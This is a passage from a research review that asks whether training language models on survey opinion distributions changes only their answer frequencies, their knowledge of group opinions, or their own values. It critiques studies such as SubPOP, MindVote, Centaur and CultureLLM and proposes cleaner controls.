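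One result seems to show that fine-tuning can improve the predicted share of people giving each answer while making the links between answers to different questions worse. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared OpinionGPT with a similar model that only received a group prompt. OpinionGPT is a set of adapters that its developers had trained on Reddit posts by different groups, such as Germans and conservatives. Its shares improved more than the prompted model's for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues then calculated each group's average answer to each of 175 questions and correlated the questions across the groups. OpinionGPT's pattern of correlations correlated with the human pattern at only 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the prompted model and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

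These correlations depend only on the groups' average answers, so a model with the right shares for every group would also get the correlations right. OpinionGPT's answers had moved closer to each group's, but its shares were still wrong in ways that misplaced the groups relative to one another. The models that Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues trained directly on the shares might do much better. Applying the same test to their existing predictions for 22 groups and 46 countries would require no new training.

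A good score would still not be evidence that a model has values. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) included among its benchmarks a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical model that reproduces the share of people giving each answer and the rank correlations between questions. The copula has no opinions, yet according to Bang and colleagues it did as well as the best language models. Realistic correlation between simulated people's answers is evidence that a model can reproduce how opinions go together, which is consistent with the second view. Evidence for the third view would have to come from how training changes the answers the model gives for itself.

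### From one topic to another

The evidence is mixed on whether models' answers fit together before they are trained on survey data. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices suggest considerable consistency. But Williams and colleagues cite Ceron and colleagues (2024), who found that most models favour particular policies but don't show a consistent ideology across policy areas.

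Jo's cross-topic experiment comes closest to testing whether survey training produces such links. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other. OpinionQA was too small to divide by topic, so Jo collected more Pew polls, most of them from 2016 to 2019. Training on politics and training on COVID-19 both led to large gains on trust in institutions. Jo finds these gains plausible, reasoning that the pandemic led to distrust and that politics often stands in for trust in institutions. However, Jo had no measure of how closely the topics were related, so this explanation came only after the results.

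The model may have picked up an attitude, such as a general distrust of government, and applied it to new questions. Or it may have learned how people use answer scales. For example, respondents might choose "somewhat" more often than "very", whatever the subject. Pew wrote all the questions, and learning such a habit would help the model on any topic with similar answer options. That would explain why almost everything improved, and the gains could be uneven because some topics share more answer scales than others. Either explanation could also account for Suh and colleagues' gains on new topics.

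To separate the two explanations, researchers could take the politics questions that share a set of options, randomly swap the human answer distributions among them, and train a second model on the result. This would preserve the habits of answering but break the link between each question's content and its answers. If the second model improved just as much on the trust questions, the gain would have nothing to do with political attitudes. Huang and colleagues ran a similar check by assigning the predicted shares to the wrong demographic groups, which raised the error in the shares from 0.024 to 0.045.

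Even if the gain did come from attitudes, it would not come from correlations among individuals' opinions. Jo concludes that the transfer depends on how correlated the topics are, but opinions on abortion and taxes could be strongly correlated across individuals even if the national share on one did not help predict the national share on the other. Jo trained the model on national shares, from which it can learn only what the public has in common, such as widespread distrust.

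It would also be unclear whose distrust the model had learned. Some of Jo's training questions address the model directly. The one on education spending, for example, includes the words "If you were deciding what the federal government should do". A shift in the model's answers about trust could therefore be a change in how it answers on its own behalf, unless it takes "you" in a poll question to mean the typical American.

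## Whether the change holds across wordings and answer formats

Someone who thinks schools need more money will give much the same answer whether "a top priority" comes first or last in the list of options, and could also state that opinion in a sentence. Opinion-distribution training adjusts a model's probabilities for option letters at the end of one kind of prompt. Rewording the prompt or asking for a different kind of answer helps show whether the training changed anything else.

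If training only corrects answer frequencies, the change should mostly hold when a question is paraphrased, because spreading an overconfident model's probability more evenly across the options helps whatever the wording. It should also mostly hold when the options are reversed or relabelled, unless the correction is tied to particular letters. But there would be no reason to expect the model to write more accurate percentages or express different opinions in sentences. If the model has learned what groups think, the percentages it writes for a named group should also become more accurate. If its own values have changed, it should express different opinions when it answers for itself in words, though its estimates of public opinion might not change.

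We can learn more from success in a new format than from failure. If the percentages the model writes became more accurate, we could rule out a correction that works only on answer letters. If they didn't, the model might have learned nothing beyond the letters, or it might have learned something that doesn't show in the new format, much as people can recognise a name they can't recall.

### Letters, positions and first tokens

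A first-token probability depends on what an option says, but also on its letter and its place in the list. Take a question with two options, X and Y. Let $u$ be the part of the log-odds of X over Y that comes from their content, and $b$ the advantage that an option gets from having the letter A. The log-odds of X are then

$$u + b \ \text{ when X is option A}, \qquad u - b \ \text{ when X is option B}$$

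Asking in both orders separates the two parts. If a model gives X a probability of 90% as option A and 40% as option B, then $u$ is 0.90 and $b$ is 1.30. Content alone would give X about 71%, and the letter has more influence on the answer than the content does. (Real models may not add the two so neatly.)

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested many models on questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. Once the researchers randomised the order of the options, the models chose each option about equally often.

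Training with the options in a single order can't separate $u$ from $b$ on any one question. Suppose a model matches the public's answers exactly on the education-spending question, with 53.8% on A, but has learned those numbers as shares for the letters A to D. If the options are reversed, it gives 53.8% to "should not be done", and its Wasserstein distance rises from 0 to 0.585. Training on thousands of questions makes such an extreme case unlikely, because the first option is popular on some questions and unpopular on others. But some letter preference would remain if first options are more popular on average. "Refused" is always the last option in the example prompts that Suh and colleagues print, so a model could also learn that the last letter gets few answers without using the option's text.

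A second problem is that the first token may not be the answer, because an instruction-tuned model often starts with words like "My answer is". Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the most probable first token often doesn't match the answer the model goes on to write. The usual training loss doesn't correct this, because it doesn't depend on how much probability goes to tokens other than the option letters. A model could give the option letters only 2% of its probability, match the public perfectly within that 2%, and begin almost every reply with something else.

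### Eight ways to collect an answer

Later work suggests that much of the instability comes from how researchers collect the answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of collecting them on ten open model set-ups, using about 32 million simulated answers. The models played individual respondents in four surveys: the American election study of 2016, the German ones of 2017 and 2025, and seven questions from a Pew poll. None of the models had been trained on opinion distributions, so the results describe models before such training.

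Each question appeared in four forms, with the options either written out or labelled with letters, and in either the original or reversed order. The table shows how well a model's answers agreed across the four forms, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

| How the answer is collected | Models of 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
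|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, only option tokens allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Next token after "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Model must write one of the options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Model writes a percentage for each option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The two remaining methods, having the model reason before it chooses and turning a free reply into percentages, both reached 0.69 with the largest models. So the same large models look erratic when researchers read off the first token but fairly steady when the models write their answers. Supplying the words "My answer is" hardly helped. Small models were inconsistent with every method, though least so with first-token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues left out runs with more than 10% invalid answers, which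 may have removed some of the worst cases.

For the methods that produce probabilities, Ahnert and colleagues measured agreement by comparing only the most probable option, which is a weakness when assessing distribution-trained models. A tiny change in probabilities can switch the top answer of a model that gives two options 51% and 49%, but not of one that gives them 95% and 5%. Training that makes a model less certain could therefore lower its kappa even if it made the probabilities more stable.

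Written percentages also matched the human distributions well. On the German elections, their total variation distance from the answers of population subgroups was 0.22 and 0.30 lower than that of first-token probabilities. On the Pew questions, which are the most similar here to SubPOP's data, the choice of method mattered much less. Written percentages reduced the Wasserstein distance by only 0.016, and making the model write a single option increased it by 0.012.

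Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. That advice may not apply to a model trained on those probabilities, but the comparison suggests that opinion-distribution training starts from the measure on which larger instruction-tuned models do worst. Some of the improvement probably comes from correcting the token probabilities, and the same model might not need that correction when it writes its answer.

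### The prompt that SubPOP uses

Suh and colleagues trained and tested their models with one prompt style, which identifies the group through an earlier survey question and its answer. They tried two other styles, but only on models they had not trained. One has the respondent say something like "I currently reside in the South", and the other tells the model to answer as if it lived there.

Prompt style mattered a good deal for the largest model. On OpinionQA, untrained Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.138 with the question-and-answer style, 0.143 with the first-person sentence and 0.209 with the instruction. All three prompts supply the same fact, yet the instruction did worse than giving every option an equal share, which has a distance of 0.178. Mistral-7B's distances varied much less, from 0.153 to 0.162.

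SubPOP's gains on new surveys and new groups therefore all come from one style of prompt. If a trained model did just as well with "I currently reside in the South", the training would have taught it something about Southerners, or at least about how to respond to a description of them. Otherwise, it might have learned to use a group's name only when the prompt gives that name as the answer to a question. Testing this would take very little work, since the prompts for the other two styles already exist.

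### Paraphrases and Distribution Shift Alignment

The closest thing to a direct test of wording comes from *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025), which set out to improve on SubPOP's method. Before their work on whole questionnaires, Huang, Li and Shao trained two Qwen3 models and Llama3-8B in two stages. The first stage is much like SubPOP training, except that the prompt gives five or six facts about a respondent, such as sex, age and political leaning, instead of one. Their printed formula for KL divergence puts the model's distribution first, the reverse of the order Suh and colleagues use. This order penalises a model mostly for giving probability to answers that few people chose, and less for neglecting answers that many people chose.

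The second stage deals with small samples. Only a dozen respondents may fit a detailed description, too few to show reliably how everyone else who fits it would answer. The method compares pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as living in a city rather than the countryside. It matches the two groups' answers by rank, pairing the median city answer with the median rural one and doing the same at every tenth of the group. It uses the differences to estimate a map from one distribution to the other, drawing on all the pairs that differ in the same way. It then applies the map to the model's prediction for the larger group to get a target for the smaller group, and training moves the smaller group's prediction toward that target.

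This stage uses no new human answers, because the maps come from the model's own first-stage predictions. The gain comes from making those predictions consistent with one another. With Qwen3-4B, the average Wasserstein distance to the full survey was 0.135 for the training sample, 0.121 after SubPOP-style training and 0.106 after both stages. (These distances aren't divided by the length of the scale.) Huang and colleagues estimate that a survey could reach the same accuracy with less than half the respondents.

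GPT-5 wrote four more versions of each prompt with the same meaning, and the wording test measured how far a model's answers differed between versions. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences multiplied by 100, so lower figures mean more consistent answers.

| Training | European Social Survey, round 11 | European Social Survey, round 9 | Chinese General Social Survey | World Values Survey | China Family Panel Studies |
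|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 1.01 |
| SubPOP-style | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

SubPOP-style training made the answers 7 to 21 times as consistent, and most of the improvement appeared before the second stage. So the change doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt, a result compatible with all three views.

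The untrained models may not have had a problem with wording to begin with, although Huang and colleagues call untrained methods highly sensitive to it. Their answers to two wordings of a question differed by about 0.013 on average before multiplication, while their average distance from the human answers, on the same measure and surveys, was between 0.21 and 0.24. The untrained models therefore gave nearly the same wrong answer whichever wording was used. Training reduced the error by a factor of about 18 to 20 and the differences between wordings by a factor of about 13, so the trained models were no more consistent, in proportion to their errors, than the untrained ones.

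The test was also fairly easy. On these five surveys, the models had trained on a sample of answers to the same questions, so they only had to recognise a familiar question in new words. The answer format didn't change, as the models still gave probabilities for option labels. A model that gave every option an equal share would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show knowledge. Huang and colleagues say their method hasn't been tested on open-ended and free-text answers.

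They also found that Qwen3-4B did almost as well when they updated only its last block and the layer that turns its output into token probabilities as when they updated all its weights. On familiar questions, the distance was 0.108 with the partial update and 0.107 with the full one. On new questions, it was 0.058 and 0.055. The earlier layers didn't change, so whatever the model needed to know about the groups must already have been available there. This fits the frequency view and also the modest form of the second view, in which training teaches a model to use what it knows. It doesn't fit well with the idea that a good match requires a deep change in the model's values, though training all the weights might still produce such a change.

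### Polls on social media

Mao, Tao and Wang made the most ambitious change of setting in *MindVote*, where they tested three SubPOP-trained models on polls from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. From 7,648 polls they kept the 1,959 that had more than 100 votes, options in a natural order and no sign of advertising or abuse. They then translated each one into the other language, English or Chinese, for a total of 3,918. Only 7% of the polls are about politics. Others are about games, phones, travel or cooking, and one is about how threatened people feel by AI replacing their jobs.

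The prompt described the model as an expert in predicting opinion distributions. It included the poll, some background, such as the share of Reddit users who live in the United States, and an instruction to reason step by step. The model then had to return the poll in JSON with a predicted percentage for each option. The score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better.

| Model | Score, general-purpose version | Score, SubPOP-trained | Top answer correct, general-purpose | Top answer correct, SubPOP-trained |
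|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 | 46.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 | 36.9% | 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 | 36.5% | 37.0% |

Predicting equal shares for every option would score 0.701. All three SubPOP-trained models did better than that but worse than their general-purpose counterparts. They also ranked the options less accurately. Two of the three were better at predicting the top answer, but by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Mao and colleagues call the result a "survey-based specialization pitfall" and conclude that training on surveys damages a model's ability to predict opinion elsewhere.

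That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two columns differ in more than survey training. The general-purpose versions are instruction-tuned, while Suh and colleagues put their adapters on base models. Mao and colleagues didn't test the same base models without the adapters, which would have isolated the effect of survey training. The published figures are consistent with Llama-3-70B scoring 0.78 on these polls without the adapter, in which case survey training improved it by 0.025, or 0.83, in which case survey training made it worse by the same amount.

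There is good reason to suspect the answer format, because SubPOP trains a model to produce one letter after "Answer:", while MindVote requires several sentences of reasoning and a correctly structured table of numbers. Base models had trouble with this sort of output even before survey training. Suh and colleagues' longer prompt, which required a JSON reply, raised the distance on OpinionQA from 0.138 to 0.166 for Llama-3-70B without survey training, even though the prompt included real answer distributions. When models answer with option letters, the ranking of the two kinds of model can reverse, as it did for Llama-2-7B before training.

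MindVote's results by topic also suggest that subject matter was not the main cause. If the SubPOP-trained models did badly because they had learned about politics and not about games, the gap should have nearly closed on social issues, which cover politics, immigration, climate and social justice. For Llama-3-70B, the gap was 0.032 on social issues, 0.038 on entertainment and 0.041 on technology. The other two models also had their smallest gaps on social issues, so familiarity may have helped a little, but most of the gap remained on every topic.

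Mao and colleagues offer another explanation, that the survey-trained models had become too dependent on background information. Removing it all lowered their scores by 7.0 to 7.5%, compared with 5.2 to 6.6% for their counterparts. But SubPOP's prompts contain no descriptions of platforms or topics, so the training can't have taught the models to rely on them. The survey-trained models also did worse as the background information grew longer, with a correlation between length and score of −0.38 for the SubPOP version of Llama-3-70B and −0.29 for the general-purpose one. A base model that struggles with long, complicated prompts would behave this way with or without survey training.

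Even with the right control and a simpler format, the polls would be a hard test of what a model learns from SubPOP. People who vote in a Weibo poll about whether to buy a new phone belong to none of the American groups in SubPOP's data. A model could learn exactly what Protestants and Republicans tell Pew and still be no better at predicting Weibo polls. MindVote does show that a SubPOP adapter on a base model is a poor choice for predicting these polls when an instruction-tuned model of the same size is available. But it doesn't show whether the training did any harm, and it doesn't measure the models' own opinions.

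### Centaur and its missing instructions

Experiments on Centaur, a related model, show how researchers can check which parts of a prompt a trained model uses. Marcel Binz's research group presented Centaur in 2025, after fine-tuning a language model on more than 10 million choices that people made in 160 psychological experiments. It predicts the choices of new participants and of people in experiments it wasn't trained on, and the group concluded that a single model may capture many aspects of human cognition. Because Centaur was trained on individual choices in laboratory tasks, any lessons apply to opinion surveys only by analogy.

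Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs a description of the task. They altered the prompts for the four tasks on which it had done best in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. The second removed everything except the choices. The third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

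A model that followed this instruction would have stopped resembling the human participants. Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised cognitive models did on all four tasks, and it also did so when the instructions were missing. When it was given only the earlier choices, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise attribute much of its advantage to the history of choices in the prompt. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in regular ways, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without using any information about what is being chosen.

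Changing the instructions did affect Centaur, though. Its predictions were significantly worse on every task in all three altered versions than with the original prompt. Liu and Ding accept that it remains sensitive to context, and suggest that the original prompts may have helped because they resemble its training data. They also say that their results don't invalidate the general approach. The instruction to answer J is an odd test in one respect, because the model was trained to predict what people did, and the people in these experiments never received that instruction. If the model keeps predicting their choices, it fails to follow the instruction, but this doesn't clearly show that it misunderstood the task.

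Researchers can also test a model by measuring a different quantity. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. A model can evidently predict which button people press without resembling them in other respects.

Survey-trained models don't have the same shortcut, because a SubPOP prompt contains only one earlier answer, the one that names the group, but they may have others. For example, options that run from "a great deal" to "not at all" give some idea of how people's answers will be distributed, whatever the question is. Researchers could delete the question, leave the group and the options, and see how much of the improvement from training remains. Whatever remained couldn't be knowledge of what the group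 thinks about that issue. They could also keep the options and swap in a question on which public opinion runs the other way. A model that uses the question should change its answer to match.

### A clean test

A better test would compare four versions of one model: base and instruction-tuned, each with the adapter on and off. Suh and colleagues have already fine-tuned both kinds of Llama-2-7B. All four versions would answer the same questions, which should be new to them and have known human answers. Researchers would then vary one thing at a time: the wording, the order of the options, the labels, or whether the model picks a letter, writes out an option, states percentages or replies in a sentence. For sentence replies, a second model would sort the answers without being given the version that wrote them. Each question would need a few hundred of these replies, since even with 200 the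 standard error of a 50% share is 3.5 percentage points.

Each question would also need to be asked in the three forms suggested earlier (about a named group, about Americans and about the model's own choice), because only the last could reveal a change in the model's own values. People's answers shift somewhat with the wording and order of a question, so it would be too strict to require that the model's answers not change at all. Where a polling organisation has asked a question in both orders, the model's answers to each version should be compared with people's answers to that version.

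The result for each format $f$ could be the improvement there as a share of the improvement in the trained format, which the formula labels 0:

$$T_f = \frac{W_f^{\text{off}} - W_f^{\text{on}}}{W_0^{\text{off}} - W_0^{\text{on}}}$$

Here $W$ is the distance from the human answers with the adapter off or on. If training cut the distance from 0.173 to 0.106 with option letters and from 0.150 to 0.130 with written percentages, $T_f$ would be 0.30. A low $T_f$ can simply mean that the untrained model was already close to the human answers in that format, as Kambhatla and colleagues found for written percentages. It would therefore help to also report whether the options that gained probability in the letter format gained it in the other formats.

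Two controls would show where an improvement came from: the prompt without its question, and an adapter trained on shuffled human answers. The second would also help explain Jo's gains across topics. If the shuffled adapter improved the written percentages as much as the real one did, the improvement couldn't come from knowledge of opinion on those issues.

The first step needs no training, because the SubPOP adapters are public. Mao and colleagues loaded them onto the base models for MindVote. Running the same polls without the adapters would show whether Llama-3-70B's score of 0.805 was a gain or a loss over the base model. Running them again with option letters as answers, with and without the adapters, would show how much of the difference came from requiring reasoning and JSON.

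## Whether multiple-choice training changes open-ended writing and advice

People usually ask an assistant to do things like draft a letter, explain a ballot measure or help them decide whether to move closer to their parents. Few ask it to pick an option from A to D, so training on opinion distributions will affect most users only if it also changes the model's open-ended writing and advice.

The training could have either effect. The loss covers only the option letter, but the adapter stays active whatever the model reads or writes.

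If training only corrects answer frequencies, the model's writing should stay the same. If the model learns what groups think, a letter it writes as a retired farmer from Texas should become more realistic, while the advice it gives in its own voice shouldn't change. If its own values change, that advice should change too.

### Eight prompts

Jo ran the most direct test. After training Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on OpinionQA, Jo gave the trained and untrained versions the same eight prompts and collected 100 replies to each. Most of the prompts, such as a greeting, a question about the capital of France, and requests for a short story and a joke, had nothing to do with public issues. Two asked for the model's thoughts on the death penalty and on universal healthcare. Jo saw "no discernible difference" between the two versions and finds this unsurprising because the training involved only option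 letters.

The result makes severe damage unlikely, since Jo would have noticed if a model had started answering everything with a single letter. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model's opinions changed. Jo read the replies for general trends and didn't count how many supported the death penalty. Even with a perfect count, 100 replies per version would give the difference in support between the two versions a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Training would have had to change support by about 20 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

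The training may not have moved the model's letter answers very far. It reduced the average Wasserstein distance by only 0.09, which a shift of 9 percentage points would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The whole change could therefore have carried over into the model's writing without anyone noticing.

There may also have been few opinions to change. The untrained model's greeting, which Jo prints, includes a disclaimer that the model has no feelings, and assistants often answer a question about the death penalty with arguments on both sides. Jo doesn't report how often either version took a side. If both gave balanced replies, training could still have given the model a preference that appears only when a user asks for a recommendation. A model with one billion parameters is far smaller than the assistants most people use and may respond differently to training.

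### When the training answers are written out

Jo's other experiment shows that training a model to match a distribution can change its writing. It used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo trained the same small model to match the share of people who gave each answer, using about 870 questions. The loss was again cross-entropy, but it covered every token of a short written answer.

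This time the replies became visibly shorter, and about one story in three broke off early. The model also wrote about a girl in a village more often than before. Its jokes became more varied, but it consistently stopped after the set-up. For example, it asked why a scarecrow had won an award and left out the punchline. Jo thinks the model learned to end its replies early because the training answers were only a word or a phrase long.

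Training on Family Feud raised the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, whereas OpinionQA training had lowered them. Each kind of training therefore hurt performance in the format it had used. Training on letters hurt multiple-choice answers, and training on short phrases hurt stories and jokes. We would expect this if the training mostly changed answering habits, since a model that has learned to stop after a few words will write worse jokes whatever its values are. But the two datasets also differ in subject and size, so the format may not be the only cause.

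A model can learn to write more like survey respondents from very little data. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don’t Respond Like Humans*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 people's written answers to the question of what AI means to them. Before training, the model wrote a paragraph about AI's potential to revolutionise industries. Afterwards, one of its replies was the single word "hype", and another said that AI would help us in our everyday lives. Its replies came closer to the human panel's in length and vocabulary. The printed examples also express a wider range of attitudes, but the researchers measured only length, readability and word variety, so their results don't show whether the share of hostile replies matched the share among people.

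Neither experiment measured stance, so both are evidence only about the form of the model's writing. They still make Jo's OpinionQA result a little more informative, because the same small model's writing changed a great deal when the training answers were words instead of letters.

### One adapter for each culture

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, such as Greek, Korean and Arabic, on answers from the World Values Survey. They used each culture's average answer to a question instead of its distribution of answers, so the results apply to distribution-trained models only by analogy. They then tested the models on about 68,600 texts from 59 datasets. In most cases, the models had to decide whether a text was offensive or hateful.

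This task requires the model to make judgements that no survey question covered, though it isn't open-ended writing because the prompt lists the possible verdicts. If an adapter had given the model a Korean outlook, it should be the best of the ten at judging what Koreans find offensive.

To measure this, Adilazuarda and colleagues introduce a score called C-DIST. Let $M_{j,i}$ be the F1 score of culture $j$'s adapter on texts from culture $i$. (F1 is high only if a model catches most of the offensive texts and rarely flags harmless ones.) For $n$ cultures,

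$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Each fraction compares a culture's own adapter with whichever adapter did best on that culture's texts. If every culture's own adapter did best on its texts, the score would be 1.

The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters did best on texts in their own languages, and the Spanish one also did best on Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Greek, Portuguese and Turkish texts. The Spanish adapter had probably become better at the task in general, since it is hard to see how learning Spanish speakers' values could make it the best at identifying offensive Bengali texts.

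Adilazuarda and colleagues then added material from NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories about everyday situations. One entry describes showing the sole of one's shoe as impolite in Egypt, and in another a visitor asks her host when she should leave. With this material, C-DIST rose to 0.89 and the average F1 score rose from 29.6 to 40.9. They conclude that the narratives made the adapters more culturally distinct.

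The published scores support that conclusion only weakly. C-DIST has no baseline for adapters that do equally well on every culture, and ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1. It is better to compare each culture's own adapter with the other nine. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, after rescaling two cultures' scores so that the best adapter gets 1, as the formula requires.

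| Training data | C-DIST (own adapter) | Average for the other nine adapters | Cultures whose own adapter is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1 of 10 |

When the adapters were trained only on survey answers, a culture's own adapter did hardly better on its texts than another culture's adapter. Adding NormAd widened this advantage from 0.04 to 0.08, which may be a real gain. But about two-thirds of the rise in C-DIST came from the adapters performing more evenly across cultures' texts, and a culture's own adapter was the best one for its texts in fewer cases than before.

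The same weakness affects the most favourable result for survey training, a C-DIST score of 0.92 for Qwen2.5-7B with adapters trained on survey answers alone. The model's average F1 score was 49.1 without any adapter and 48.5 with each culture's own. The adapters had some effect, since the scores for some cultures changed by five or six points. But ten adapters that barely changed a capable model's behaviour would perform similarly and also get a high C-DIST score, so the 0.92 is not strong evidence that these adapters learned ten different outlooks.

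### Better answers or better-formatted answers?

Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for some of the improvement, which is that survey training made the models better at following instructions without necessarily improving their understanding of cultural values. Before training, many of the models' replies contained no verdict. The share of invalid replies fell from 21.2% to 10.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama, from 20.1% to 14.7% for the base version, and to zero for Gemma and Qwen.

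The prompts make this very plausible. The training examples and the test prompts both label the question "Question" and the reply "Answer", with the same punctuation. A model that had learned to put a short reply after "Answer" would do better on the test even if it had learned nothing from the survey's content.

Even with this help, the instruction-tuned Llama's average F1 score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. It gave half as many invalid replies, which suggests that its valid verdicts had become less accurate. The base version improved from 23.8 to 27.2. Both versions also lost slightly in general knowledge, as Jo's model did. The instruction-tuned Llama's MMLU score fell from 45.4 without an adapter to an average of 42.8 with one, and the base version's fell by 1.5 points.

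These findings challenge the more optimistic results of *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), from which Adilazuarda and colleagues took their training data and tests. Li and colleagues chose 50 questions from the World Values Survey and had GPT-4 rephrase them to produce more training examples. They trained a separate GPT-3.5 model on the average answers of each of nine cultures. On the 59 datasets, these models outscored the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average. A single model trained on all nine cultures outscored it by only about 4%.

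The advantage of the separate models is some evidence that they learned things specific to each culture. But Adilazuarda and colleagues found the opposite with the instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 34.6 with one adapter for all the cultures and 28.0 with separate ones. Some of the tests are also an odd measure of cultural values, since they involve judging whether a message is spam. The main results for CultureLLM don't show how well the Korean model judged Turkish texts, so they don't distinguish knowledge of a culture from general skill at the task.

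Li and colleagues' study is one of the few to test longer answers after survey training. GPT-4 wrote 65 questions on the survey's topics, the trained and untrained models answered them, and Gemini Pro decided which answers to accept. The trained models did better for eight of the nine cultures. For Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they led by 14 answers out of 65, which could be chance, because leads of up to about 15 would be common if the models were equally good and every question had a winner. The Korean and Portuguese models had much clearer leads, of 40 and 37.

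Acceptance by Gemini Pro doesn't measure an answer's stance, so we can't tell whether the answers moved toward what people in each culture believe. The examples do suggest that training made the models more willing to take sides. GPT-3.5 tended to write long replies that considered several perspectives and called for respect, while the trained models gave short, direct opinions. Li and colleagues regard this as an improvement. In an assistant that millions of people consult, this would be a significant change even if its opinions had stayed the same. However, the prompts told the models that they were chatbots that knew the culture in question well, and the study doesn't show whether the change also appears without that instruction.

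### Do survey answers predict conduct?

Li and colleagues justify training on surveys partly by citing research on attitude-behaviour consistency, which holds that people's opinions match their actions. If the same were true of models, changing a model's survey answers might also change its advice. Several recent studies have compared survey answers and advice in models that had no survey training.

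Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit, such as problems at work or in a marriage. For each dilemma, a model chose between actions that expressed different values. The values a model endorsed on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those it chose in the dilemmas. The models were slightly less consistent than the 47 human participants, whose correlation was 0.41.

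Values may also have little influence on choices in these dilemmas. All ten models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and their average choices correlated at 0.99 with the human average. Perhaps the models and most people avoided the actions that expressed power because those actions were bad advice. The dilemmas were also multiple-choice questions, so they aren't evidence about written advice.

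Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) examined written advice in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They collected 4,941 situations in which somebody asks for guidance. For each situation, a model first labeled whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of the ten values. It then wrote the advice, and a second model identified the values the advice expressed. GPT-4o's advice matched its labels with a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.45, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. For three of the four models tested, the score fell slightly when the model reasoned through the problem first.

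Some of this mismatch is harmless. A model may say that advice should encourage kindness but write a short reply that never mentions it. The scoring counts the reply as neutral, and therefore as a mismatch, though nothing in it goes against kindness. On average, GPT-4o's stated and expressed values differed by about a third of a step on a scale where encouraging and discouraging are two steps apart. *Pseudo-Deliberation* reasonably calls the gap systematic, but the model seldom advised people to do the opposite of what it had endorsed. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) also found substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models, and their size varied by culture and topic.

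The weakest link between models' self-descriptions and their open-ended writing appears in a study that used human raters. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing too many requests. A panel of 151 people then rated 2,500 of the models' open-ended replies. The models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The correlation for wordiness was somewhat higher, at 0.40.

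The way the questions are asked accounts for part of the gap. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a card game, and then had them do the task. On three tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence and giving in to social pressure, the average correlation between stated intentions and behavior was 0.40, about as high as in people. Questions about broad personality traits did not predict behavior.

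But in this part of the experiment, the models could still see their earlier answers in the conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior disappeared for giving in to social pressure and held up better for honesty and implicit bias. For implicit bias the link was negative, with models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes producing more of them. Users normally talk to an assistant without its questionnaire answers in the conversation, so the separate conversations are a better guide to the behavior they will encounter.

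### Changing the answers without changing the advice

All these correlations compare existing models, or different values within the same model, so they don't show whether changing a model's survey answers also changes its advice. The most useful evidence for this question comes from experiments that deliberately change the answers.

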